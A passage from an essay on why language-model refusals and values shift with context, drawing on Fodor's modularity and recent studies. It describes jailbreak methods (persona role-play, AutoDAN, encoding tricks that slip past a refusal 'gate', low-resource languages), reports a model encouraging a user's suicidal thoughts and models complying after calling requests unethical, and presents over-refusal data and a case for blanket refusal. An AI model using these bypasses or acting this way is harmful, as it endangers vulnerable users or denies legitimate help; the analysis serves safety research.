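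To rule this out for factual questions, the researchers trained a new probe that also gave the right result on opposite day. They then gave Gemma an existing conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as a god and praises the power of chakras, energy centres in some spiritual traditions. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero.

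This change was easy to undo. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth with the side it was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes. Their results also show that drift is hard to measure, because a reversed score could mean either that the model now represents a false claim as true or that the direction has a different meaning in that conversation.

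### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model's character, like its beliefs, can be measured in its activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The method starts from a description of a trait and compares the model's activations when its replies show the trait with those when they don't. Researchers can use the resulting direction to monitor the trait, to strengthen or weaken it, and to detect when fine-tuning has changed it.

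Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester. They averaged the activations over the replies in each role and did the same for the model's normal replies. The assistant axis is the difference

$$v = \bar a_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar a_k,$$

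where $\bar a_k$ is the average for role $k$ and $K$ is the number of roles the model fully adopted. This direction closely matches the main way in which the roles differ from one another. One end resembles consultants and reviewers, and the other resembles ghosts, bards and prophets.

Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model along the axis. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them away from it, although the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

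A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, rather than drifting slowly over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell. In another example, Qwen 3 32B played a broker who traded on inside information and readily gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back towards the assistant end and refused the next harmful request about half the time, so the role had not permanently replaced its usual character.

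Distance from the assistant end of the axis is also a poor measure of values. Models further from that end gave harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon was more harmful. The axis mainly measures whether the model is in its usual character, not what has replaced that character.

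Lu and colleagues tried to limit this movement with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big),$$

where $v$ now has length one and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted score along the axis. If $\langle h, v\rangle$ is above $\tau$, nothing changes. Suppose instead that $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), $h$ is (3, 1) and $\tau$ is 5. The score is 2.6, which is 2.4 too low, so the method adds 2.4 times $v$ and gets (4.44, 2.92), whose score is exactly 5.

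The researchers set $\tau$ so that a quarter of the scores in their role-play data fell below it, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the suicidal user, the capped Llama recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

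Capping comes closer to encapsulation than most defences because no text, however persuasive, can push the capped quantity below a fixed level at those layers. But text can still affect the model along every other direction. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the best of many settings and did not test models that reason before answering.

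### The model's own reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, the reasoning becomes part of the context for its answer. This might make the model more likely to refuse, by giving it a chance to notice a trick, or less likely, by giving it a justification for complying. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compares models with and without written reasoning under four kinds of jailbreak. The Qwen3 models provide the cleanest comparison because a setting turns their reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

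Reasoning usually made the attacks more successful. It raised the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that automatically evolves readable jailbreak prompts, from 22.9% to 40.2% against Qwen3 8B on the AdvBench requests. Among the exceptions, the success rate of one attack against the smaller Qwen3 1.7B fell from 75.6% to 55.2%. In many successful attacks, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the request was illegal or unethical, then answered anyway, often "for educational purposes".

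Yang also showed that reasoning can strengthen refusal. The method begins the model's reasoning with a sentence about first checking whether the request is safe. This reduced AutoDAN's success rate against Qwen3 8B from 40.2% to zero, but the rate against the smallest model stayed at about 97%. The opening of the reasoning can therefore determine whether the model refuses, which gives context a new way to influence refusal. An attacker who can write the opening could instead supply an excuse for complying.

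A model's stated reasons may not drive its choice, either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the sophistication of models' moral justifications with the actions they chose in six dilemmas. The sophistication of the justification didn't determine the action, which depended mainly on the dilemma. If a model changes its answer after an argument and then repeats the argument, this is only weak evidence that the argument caused the change.

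### Stable values, or values that depend on the persona

These results could mean that a model has stable values, which a persona or an argument overrides somewhere between evaluation and action. They could also mean that the model has no values independent of context, and that its weights only let it infer what the character it is playing would prefer.

The harm signal that survives role-play is weaker evidence of stable values than it seems, and so is reasoning in which the model calls a request unethical before complying. Both suggest that the model recognises harm, but a model can recognise harm without being against it. A model playing a villain has to recognise which actions are harmful in order to choose them, so we would expect recognition to survive whether or not its values are stable.

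Factual beliefs raise the same difficulty. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested it on false claims the figures would have believed. A Darwin persona, for example, should accept that light travels through an invisible ether. They placed a truth probe's scores on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Prompting the model to play a figure changed what it said but had little effect on the scores. Even fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers raised the scores for these claims by only 0.05.

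The researchers also made the fine-tuned models assert such a claim and then told them that many experts disagreed. The models stood by the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true. They often gave up the claim while staying in character. More intensive character training had a deeper effect. It raised the probe scores by 0.12, and the models defended 62% of the claims. Emergent misalignment raised the scores for false claims about historical evils by 0.28. Both of these changes come about through training, so they are diachronic.

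These results are hard to reconcile with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. One difference is that Lampinen and colleagues' model had already acted out a position over several turns, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly gave theirs a description of a character. The two studies also used different models and questions. They agree in one respect, since a historical persona slightly raised the scores of false claims the figure would have believed, relative to other false claims. A persona in the prompt can evidently alter how a model represents facts, to a degree that depends on the setting.

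The most direct evidence about values concerns preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had two models choose which of two tasks to complete. They used these choices to calculate how strongly each model preferred each task, then trained a probe to predict the strength of these preferences from the activations at the end of the task. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the actual preferences at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B.

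They then compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. In Gemma's usual character, the harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. With a similar probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text, the evil persona also raised the harmful tasks' scores relative to the harmless ones, but they stayed lower. The wording of the conversation therefore doesn't seem to explain the reversal.

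The direction also affected what Gemma did. Adding it to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other moved the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. It worked under other personas too, and in open-ended conversations it made the evil persona more evil. The direction seems to represent what the current character prefers. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas.

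This favours the view that values depend on the persona but doesn't settle the question. A probe trained to predict choices will tend to find something close to the choice, so it could miss a stable evaluation elsewhere in the network. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, and the probe hardly transferred between Qwen's usual character and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

Better tests would measure recognition, preference and action in the same runs, with the request held fixed. The two readings make different predictions:

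| Measurement | Stable values, overridden later | Values that depend on the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the usual character's preferences while the model plays a villain | They remain present somewhere in the activations | Only the villain's preferences are present |
| Copy the preference signal from a normal run into the villain's run | Little changes, because the signal was already there and something later overrides it | The model goes back to its usual choices |
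| Repair the link between evaluation and action | Refusal returns for harmful requests | The model follows the villain's preferences more closely |

A single probe could miss stable preferences that do exist, so the swaps are more informative than the search. The effects of the swaps also need to be selective. If copying a signal makes the model refuse harmless requests too, it may have added a general tendency to refuse without restoring any values.

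Present evidence suggests that models' recognition of harm is fairly stable under role-play, as are most of their factual beliefs under a persona set by a prompt. Their preferences appear much less stable, at least in Gemma. If that holds for other models, protecting a model's knowledge of what is harmful would not be enough to protect its values.

### When a change of mind is warranted

Even a model with stable values should sometimes change its verdict. A new fact about a case may show that an action is safer than it looked, or that the model has misapplied a rule. An influence on the verdict is warranted if it bears on whether the action is right and the model has some reason to believe what it is being told. Praise and a countdown unrelated to the danger both fail this test.

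One can test for unwarranted influence by changing how someone presents a case without changing what happened. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used this design for ethical dilemmas. In some versions the narrator says they feel justified, and in others they say their friends agree with them. The narrator's confidence shouldn't change the verdict. The friends' agreement is slightly less clear, because other people's judgement can be evidence, but friends who have heard only one side provide very little.

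A complete test also needs cases where relevant facts change. In an invented example, model A changes its verdict in 70% of cases when a relevant fact changes and in 10% when only the framing changes. For model B, the figures are 4% and 1%. Model B is better encapsulated, but relevant facts rarely affect its verdict. It would still score better on the measure $D$ from the formal test, because $D$ counts every change equally. Researchers should therefore calculate $D$ separately for relevant and irrelevant contexts.

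The persuasion experiments provide little evidence that current models make this distinction well. In the study by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases when the persuading model used information and in 64.4% when it cited the opinions of high-status people. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, both figures were 24.4%, and DeepSeek V3.1 responded more to status than to information. The comparison is rough because the persuading models may have mixed the techniques.

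Even a model that weighed reasons perfectly would have trouble, because it usually can't check what a user tells it. A real pharmacist and an impostor can type the same words. Suppose that complying does an amount of good $b$ if the user's claim is true and an amount of harm $h$ if it is false, and that the claim has probability $p$ of being true. Complying is worthwhile on balance if

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{h}{b+h}.$$

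If the harm would be ten times the good, the claim has to be at least 91% likely to be true. If it would be a thousand times the good, the claim has to be at least 99.9% likely, and hardly anything a stranger types could justify that much confidence. For the most dangerous requests, it may therefore be reasonable to refuse whatever the argument, even though some of the arguments are sound. Refusing questions about a medicine's dose in the same way would turn away many people with good reasons to ask.

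Rigidity is also a problem if the model's rule is mistaken, because nobody could correct it by explaining the mistake in conversation. Developers could still correct it through training, but only if they noticed the mistake, and they would have fewer chances to notice it if the model ignored objections.

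## What a safety mechanism without context would miss

A refusal mechanism that used only the request would be unaffected by any surrounding persona, story or argument, but it would also miss facts that often determine whether the request is harmful. Fodor argued that minds cannot form beliefs under such a restriction, and his reasons apply, with some adjustment, to judgements of harm.

### Fodor's argument about belief

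Fodor distinguished input systems, such as vision and language comprehension, from central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out his argument that central systems are not modular roughly as follows:

1. Central systems fix beliefs, meaning that they settle what a person takes to be true.
2. Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
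4. So an encapsulated system cannot fix beliefs (from 2 and 3).
5. Modular systems are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modular (from 1, 4 and 5).

A process is isotropic if anything the thinker knows could be relevant to it. Fodor took science as his model, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find the connection. A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if its result depends on properties of the thinker's whole body of beliefs. For example, one hypothesis may fit more simply than another with everything scientists already accept, which nobody can discover by examining the hypothesis alone.

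Fodor thought psychologists could study a module in isolation, because it behaves there much as it does in the whole mind, but couldn't do this with a process that may draw on any information in the mind. Developers have the same problem when they test a safety mechanism that can use the whole conversation. Its results on isolated requests are weak evidence of what it will do in practice.

### One request with two verdicts

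Suppose a user asks how to turn off location sharing on a phone without alerting the other person. Someone leaving a violent partner may need the answer to stay safe. An adult who plans to meet a thirteen-year-old in secret could use the same answer to keep the child's parents from finding her. Both requests have the same wording and the same correct answer, so a mechanism that receives only the request has to treat both users alike.

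This judgement is isotropic. If the user asked earlier what time a certain school finishes, that could change the verdict, although a developer listing the facts relevant to phone settings would be unlikely to include school timetables. It is also Quinean. The user may have an innocent explanation for each question, such as being the girl's uncle and planning a surprise. Each explanation is believable, but together they may require too many coincidences.

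Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in the conversation. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes an example in which a user asks for common gaslighting tactics to check whether someone is manipulating them. A manipulator could ask in the same words. Removing encapsulation gives a safety mechanism access to the rest of the system's information, but that information may not include who is asking.

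### How far the argument reaches

Everyday judgement may use much less information than science does. Scientists can spend decades looking for a link between two fields, whereas a person usually forms a belief in seconds and a chatbot has to reply about as fast. One could therefore resist Fodor's conclusion by denying that central processes are global, that is, isotropic and Quinean. But the argument requires only that judgement be fairly global, as it is in the phone case, where a school timetable is relevant.

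The argument has a gap when applied to harm. A mechanism can always produce a verdict from the request alone, and the verdict will often be right. Fodor's reasoning shows that such a mechanism must make mistakes whenever the context matters. It doesn't show how many, or whether they are worse than the mistakes of a mechanism that attackers can manipulate through context.

One could also deny that global processes require unencapsulated systems, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as the least attractive reply, because being global and being encapsulated conflict almost by definition. Carruthers takes the remaining option and denies that modules must be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense.

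### Using some outside information but not all

Carruthers calls Fodor's property narrow-scope encapsulation and contrasts it with wide-scope encapsulation, in which a system can use some outside information but not all of it. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) interpret wide-scope encapsulation to mean that the system can query any small part of what the mind knows, and which part may differ from case to case.

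The philosophers Currie and Sterelny objected that people's ability to understand one another can't be encapsulated, because detective stories depend on readers using remote facts to decide whether a character is credible. Carruthers replied that a specialised system for understanding minds could query other systems for the facts it needs.

Chandra and colleagues use SQL, a language for searching databases, to show how this could work. SQL can find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats within a mile of a station, although it contains no information about flats or stations. The programmer supplies the list of flats and a way to calculate distances, and SQL supplies general methods for sorting and filtering. Their own language, memo, does something similar for reasoning about people. In one program, a hungry student looks for a food truck. Ordinary code describes the campus, and memo calculates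 what the student will probably do given her beliefs and goals.

A mechanism for judging harm could have the same structure. Other parts of the model would supply a fixed rule with a few inputs, such as how severe the harm could be and how likely the user is to cause it. No story could change how the rule weighs these inputs. This might stop role-play attacks, in which the model mostly still recognizes harm but that recognition has less effect on whether it refuses. It would do little against a user who lies about being a pharmacist, because the lie would change the inputs.

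Something also has to choose the mechanism's inputs, and noticing that a school timetable matters is an isotropic task. Fodor raised a similar problem for the view that the mind consists entirely of modules, since something must send each piece of information to the right module. The psychologist Clark Barrett replied that modules could share a workspace and each pick up only the information that fits it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. But a developer would then have to specify in advance what information fits a harm module, and that specification would probably leave out school timetables.

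Carruthers also argued that minds need wide-scope encapsulation to think fast enough. The philosopher Richard Samuels answered that a system only has to limit how much of its knowledge it uses, which it can do even with access to all of it. Brooke-Wilson (2023) goes further and argues that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for feasible computation.

Transformers support this criticism. Each attention head can weigh every earlier position in the text, and the model still replies quickly. It doesn't necessarily consider every possible combination of facts, but developers have little reason to seal off a safety mechanism for the sake of speed, so the case for doing so has to rest on security.

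### Prohibitions that ignore context

A developer could accept Fodor's argument and still have a model judge a few kinds of request without considering context. For example, the model might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent no matter who asks. It would turn away some legitimate chemists, and the developer would accept that in advance.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the alternative is. Let $p$ be the share of such requests that come from legitimate users, $b$ the benefit of answering one of them, and $h$ the harm of answering a malicious one. A mechanism that considers context wrongly refuses a share $\alpha$ of the legitimate requests and wrongly answers a share $\beta$ of the malicious ones. Refusing everyone is better if

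$$(1-\alpha)\,p\,b < \beta\,(1-p)\,h.$$

The left side is the benefit a blanket refusal gives up, and the right side is the harm it prevents. In an invented example, 99% of users are legitimate, and the contextual mechanism wrongly refuses 5% of them and wrongly answers 10% of the malicious users. If $b$ is 1, the left side is about 0.94 and the right side is 0.001 times $h$. Refusing everyone is then better only if the harm from one malicious success is more than about 940 times the benefit of one legitimate answer. Instructions for a nerve agent could meet that condition, but advice on phone settings probably wouldn't.

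Persuasion raises $\beta$, so the more easily attackers can mislead the contextual mechanism, the more kinds of request a developer should put under a blanket rule.

The formula assumes that the rule catches every request it is meant to cover. A rule applied to one request at a time would miss a recipe spread over ten innocent-looking questions, so enforcing even an absolute prohibition may require checking earlier messages. Many rules are also hard to define by topic. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is inadequate in cybersecurity, where the same assistance can help both attackers and defenders. It proposes assessing requests on several dimensions that affect the balance between offence and defence. Blanket rules therefore seem best suited to a small number of extreme harms.

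### Whether an unresponsive judgement is irrational

A refusal that no explanation can change looks irrational. Jenkin asks whether encapsulation excuses this kind of failure in people. She starts from the principle that a belief should respond to all the relevant reasons a person has. On a view she calls Lenience, the principle doesn't apply when encapsulation prevents a reason from affecting the belief. On the opposite view, Austerity, it still applies in full.

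She rejects both because of particular cases. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street ran east to west, that a nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He hadn't noticed the conflict because he kept the beliefs in separate mental compartments. His beliefs were still irrational, which counts against Lenience. A person who understands refraction may automatically believe for a moment that a pencil in water is bent. This hardly seems irrational, which counts against Austerity.

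In one intermediate case, two employees both receive excellent reviews. The first believes she is doing well but can't stop feeling like a fraud, while the second feels confident but keeps believing she is about to lose her job. The second seems more irrational, and Jenkin explains this by saying that emotion is more encapsulated than belief. On her view, Architectural Sensitivity, a failure to respond to reasons is less irrational the more encapsulated the system that produced it.

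Suppose a model can explain why a pharmacist should get an answer but refuses to give it. On Jenkin's view, the refusal is irrational to some degree if the refusal mechanism is only resistant, but not if it is completely sealed. However, her view concerns human beliefs, and a model's refusal may not express a belief.

Even if the refusal isn't irrational, the design may be at fault. Lenience is appealing partly because people don't choose the structure of their minds, but this reason doesn't apply to a model, since developers choose its structure. Developers can also make up for some of the rigidity by retraining the model after bad refusals. Jenkin counts slow change through learning as a way of responding to reasons, so retraining would make the mechanism responsive over months, though not during a conversation.

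People see a pencil in water as bent but still conclude that it is straight. Similarly, as a compromise, a sealed detector could raise an alarm that a later stage could overrule using context. However, an attacker who controls the context could then influence that later stage.

### A gate that acts too early

Current models already have a related problem, in which an early stage determines the outcome before later stages have finished processing the text. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces how models get from detecting a sensitive subject to refusing. Its most detailed analysis used Qwen3 8B and questions about Chinese politics. In that model, a signal that the subject is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17, called the gate, reads this signal and writes a small signal of its own. Heads in layers 22 and 23, called amplifiers, strengthen the gate's signal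 and push the model towards refusal. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position, so they don't process the content again.

To find the gate, Frank swapped the output of one head at a time between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one. Putting the gate's output from the harmless prompt into the sensitive run weakened the refusal signal, and the reverse swap strengthened the signal in the harmless run. Disabling the gate also weakened five of the six amplifiers tested, by 5% to 26%. Frank found a similar pattern using swaps in twelve models with 2 to 72 billion weights, but ran the full analysis on only three of them.

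The gate is better understood as the main entry point to a process that involves many heads, and the word "gate" may suggest more control than one head has. In the twelve models, replacing the output of the main gate candidate reduced the refusal signal by only 1.0% to 8.4%. In Phi-4-mini, removing a single head didn't change the model's behaviour, while removing 26 heads eliminated 40% of refusals in a small test.

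Frank then disguised the prompts with a simple encoding. Phi-4-mini refused 99.2% of 120 harmful prompts in plain text but none of the encoded ones, which it treated as puzzles. The effect of swapping the gate's output fell by 99% in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, and by 70% in Qwen3 8B. At the gate's layer, encoded harmful prompts looked much like harmless ones. The harm score of these encoded prompts rose above the harmless level in deeper layers of Phi-4-mini, but only after the gate had acted.

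When Frank copied the gate's plain-text output into the encoded run, Phi-4-mini refused 58 of the 120 prompts, or 48%. Many of the components after the gate therefore still worked and lacked only its signal. The same change restored no refusals in a test of eight prompts on Qwen3 8B, where the work is spread across more heads.

The gate can't use the results of later layers because each layer of a transformer reads only what earlier layers have produced. Anything the model works out in layer 30 can reach layer 17 only after the model has written a token, and only if that token conveys it. During a single pass, the gate is therefore strictly encapsulated from later processing that might have helped. In Fodor's terms, it is fast and shallow. But the preceding text still affects it, including any framing an attacker writes. Frank found that the same sensitive word produced different detection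 scores in different framings.

This interpretation assumes that the later layers recover some of the prompt's meaning, which Frank's experiment doesn't establish. The rising score may reflect the work of handling encoded text, regardless of its meaning. In that case, the model never understood the request, so the gate didn't miss anything the model knew. Comparing encoded harmful prompts with encoded harmless ones would help distinguish the two explanations. If the later layers do recover the meaning, a model could check for harm again while it writes, as HARC trains models to do.

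### Harm recognised across languages but not refused

Translation can also separate recognition from refusal. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model built for English and major Indian languages. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

The researchers compared harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In layer 11, in the middle of the network, the harm direction was almost the same in all six languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. A probe identified the language 99.6% of the time in layer 1 but only 40% of the time in layer 11.

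Refusal develops later and along a nearly perpendicular direction. The experts whose activity best tracked harm also became specific to each language. Kompella and Mahajan compared the top ten experts in English with the top ten in each Indian language, dividing the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts across the two lists. The average overlap fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in the last layer, about what chance would produce. This could explain why a model recognises harm in Tamil and still fails to refuse, but the evidence is only correlational.

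Intervening on the harm direction provides stronger evidence. Adding it once in layer 10 had no lasting effect because the change faded within about two layers. Adding it at every step while the model wrote turned 65% of the harmful answers into refusals and led the model to refuse only 4% of harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful answers. The shared harm signal can therefore produce refusal in these languages, but it doesn't always do so on its own.

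Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap does not come from a failure to detect harm. That may be too strong, since the harm signal was considerably larger in English than in any of the Indian languages. They also found the same loss of overlap between experts in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English.

In languages with very little training data, models get worse even at recognizing harmful prompts. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of translated harmful prompts in the languages with the most data, such as English and Spanish, and over 70% in the two language groups with the least. In the better-supported of those two groups, which includes Turkish and Hindi, probes could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Yoruba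 and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the late layers.

In the middle group, the model has the information it needs to refuse, but that information doesn't affect refusal enough. Fodor's second condition for a module was that it can't access some information available elsewhere in the system. Training seems to have produced something similar here by accident, which makes the model less safe.

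### The price in refused requests

The opposite error is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, which is uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three open models refused 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 ordinary chat prompts, some of which may have deserved a refusal.

Models can refuse harmless requests far more often in fields where legitimate and dangerous work look alike. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that models refused 20% of biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones, whereas a model that judged the actual risk would have refused the borderline prompts more often.

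*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a model can look well calibrated on one set of prompts and refuse far too much on another, so no single figure describes its over-refusal. Evaluators agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less about which answers were harmful (0.36).

In the survey from *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, 66.3% of respondents said a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes people who sought mental-health support from chatbots and felt insulted or watched when the model treated them as a risk. Mental-health professionals in the same study pointed out that a clinician would have explored what the person needed. Child-safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) disagreed that refusal should be the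 standard for a safe reply, and the study suggests that a chatbot could ask for missing context.

Ignoring context explains only part of over-refusal, because models also use context badly. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on harmless legal tasks. Starting the prompt with a statement such as "I'm a defense lawyer" made refusals 2 to 20 times more common, even though it gave the models more reason to help.

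Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that an earlier refusal can change whether a model answers the same request. Each request was for an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved some criticism. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after first refusing a more extreme version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Starting with a harmless factual question made all nine models less likely to answer. An encapsulated mechanism would avoid these errors, since the earlier exchange doesn't make the opinion more or less acceptable.

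### Whether models respond to the context that matters

*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested how realistic statements about the user affect answers to cybersecurity requests. On 50 tasks, the answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals fell from 54.5% to 20.8% with one of the statements, and it helped no more with legitimate requests. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of legitimate requests it answered fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the statement.

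Opus 5.5 thus had a perfect record on risky requests but refused nearly half the legitimate ones, even without added context. The stable models are harder to assess, because anyone can claim to be a security researcher and ignoring the claim may be sensible. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found similar stability when the stated goal changed from misleading others to improving a document. Refusals fell only from 44.2% to 41%, and with just 13 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

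A better test would change facts that the user can't just assert. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) does this for AI agents that work inside a company. It keeps the request the same and changes the company's own records of what the user may do. In other versions, it hides the record that should decide the case or rewrites irrelevant ones. A good agent should base its decision on the permission record and ignore the irrelevant changes. This design separately measures whether an agent responds to context that matters and whether it is swayed by context that doesn't.

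Training seems able to improve both how well a model responds to relevant changes in context and how well it ignores irrelevant ones. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) presents JudiAct, a model trained to judge the safety of text and images. When the safety rules changed in ways that altered the right decision, JudiAct scored 70.2% on a combined measure of diagnosis and action, compared with 17.7% for a model with 8 billion weights that lacked this training. When only the order or labels of the rules changed, JudiAct kept the correct action 88.9% of the time. General-purpose models can also do some of this when they judge safety. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that explaining the request improved their verdicts on one of two datasets, while irrelevant information had little effect on most of the models.

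### Weighing conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that models will remain easy to exploit until they can reason about which norm matters most in a given case. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. For example, a student might say they are preparing for a debate and ask for a one-sided speech that amounts to hate speech. Even if the student is telling the truth, the model can't be both fully helpful and fully harmless. Millière thinks the most effective jailbreaks work by creating such conflicts or making one of the norms seem irrelevant.

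He draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty and what a person ought to do all things considered. A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action but can give way to a stronger one, as when someone breaks a promise in order to prevent a serious accident. What a person ought to do all things considered depends on weighing these duties in the particular case. People often fail to do this when they are hurried or tired, and con artists exploit that. With time to think, people can ask what would happen if they helped and whether there is a safer way to meet the need.

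According to Millière, standard training doesn't give models this ability. It strengthens separate tendencies to help and to refuse, and the prompt's wording determines which one prevails. He calls such alignment shallow because the harmful abilities remain in the model and the learned refusals extend only to prompts similar to those used in training. He rejects the explanation that models are merely gullible, because a story they can identify as implausible when asked directly may still work as a jailbreak.

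Written reasoning did not solve the problem in Millière's examples from DeepSeek R1, which sometimes wrote down a safety concern and then complied with the request. He sees more promise in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to recall written safety policies and reason about how they apply. It reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal in the model o1, but o1 still failed against 28% of attacks in a test using the most effective jailbreaks.

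Developers could strengthen a model's internal safety mechanisms without teaching it to deliberate, but Millière argues that such methods can be circumvented and greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. HARC is a partial counterexample because it reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests in two models. However, it was weak against obfuscated requests, which supports his point that these methods depend on how a model already represents harm.

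Another objection is that people can deliberate and still fall for manipulation. Millière answers that people are mostly fooled when deliberation fails or never starts, and that officials trained to protect secrets are very hard to fool. But such officials may owe much of their resistance to fixed procedures. An official who must never disclose a password by telephone doesn't need to weigh the caller's reasons, because the organisation weighed the competing considerations when it wrote the rule. The human comparison therefore supports careful reasoning about which rules to adopt at least as much as fresh reasoning about every request.

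Deliberation also gives attackers something to influence. In Yang's experiments, written reasoning usually made jailbreaks more successful. Millière could say that this wasn't genuine deliberation, but if every failure counts as not genuine, no experiment could count against his view. His criteria require a model to detect the conflict, weigh the norms accurately, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on the result. Researchers could test his view by checking whether models that meet the first three criteria on new cases also resist jailbreaks better.

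A model can't work out who is asking in the phone case by weighing norms, but it could ask a question or direct the user to a domestic-violence service that helps people secure their phones. The referral would help someone escaping a violent partner and be of little use to someone planning to abduct a child. A mechanism that sees only the request and returns only "harmful" or "harmless" could not produce that reply.

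## Monitors that read the model's activations or its text

Besides relying on refusal, developers can add a monitor, a second mechanism that checks the prompt or the reply and can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Kramár, Engels and colleagues argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that training models to reject harmful requests is not robust enough, and they describe work behind the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. A monitor doesn't have to help the user or stay in character, so it might be encapsulated even though refusal is not.

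Whether it is depends on what it reads. Monitors come in three main kinds:

| Monitor | What it reads | What can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's activations | Any text that changes those activations |
| Guard model (a separate classifier) | The prompt, the reply or both, as text | Any wording in the text it receives |
| The model itself | The conversation, including its own earlier turns | The whole conversation and the model's own part in it |

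### Why a frozen probe is not encapsulated

A linear probe turns the activation $x_t$ at token position $t$ into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = w \cdot x_t + b, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

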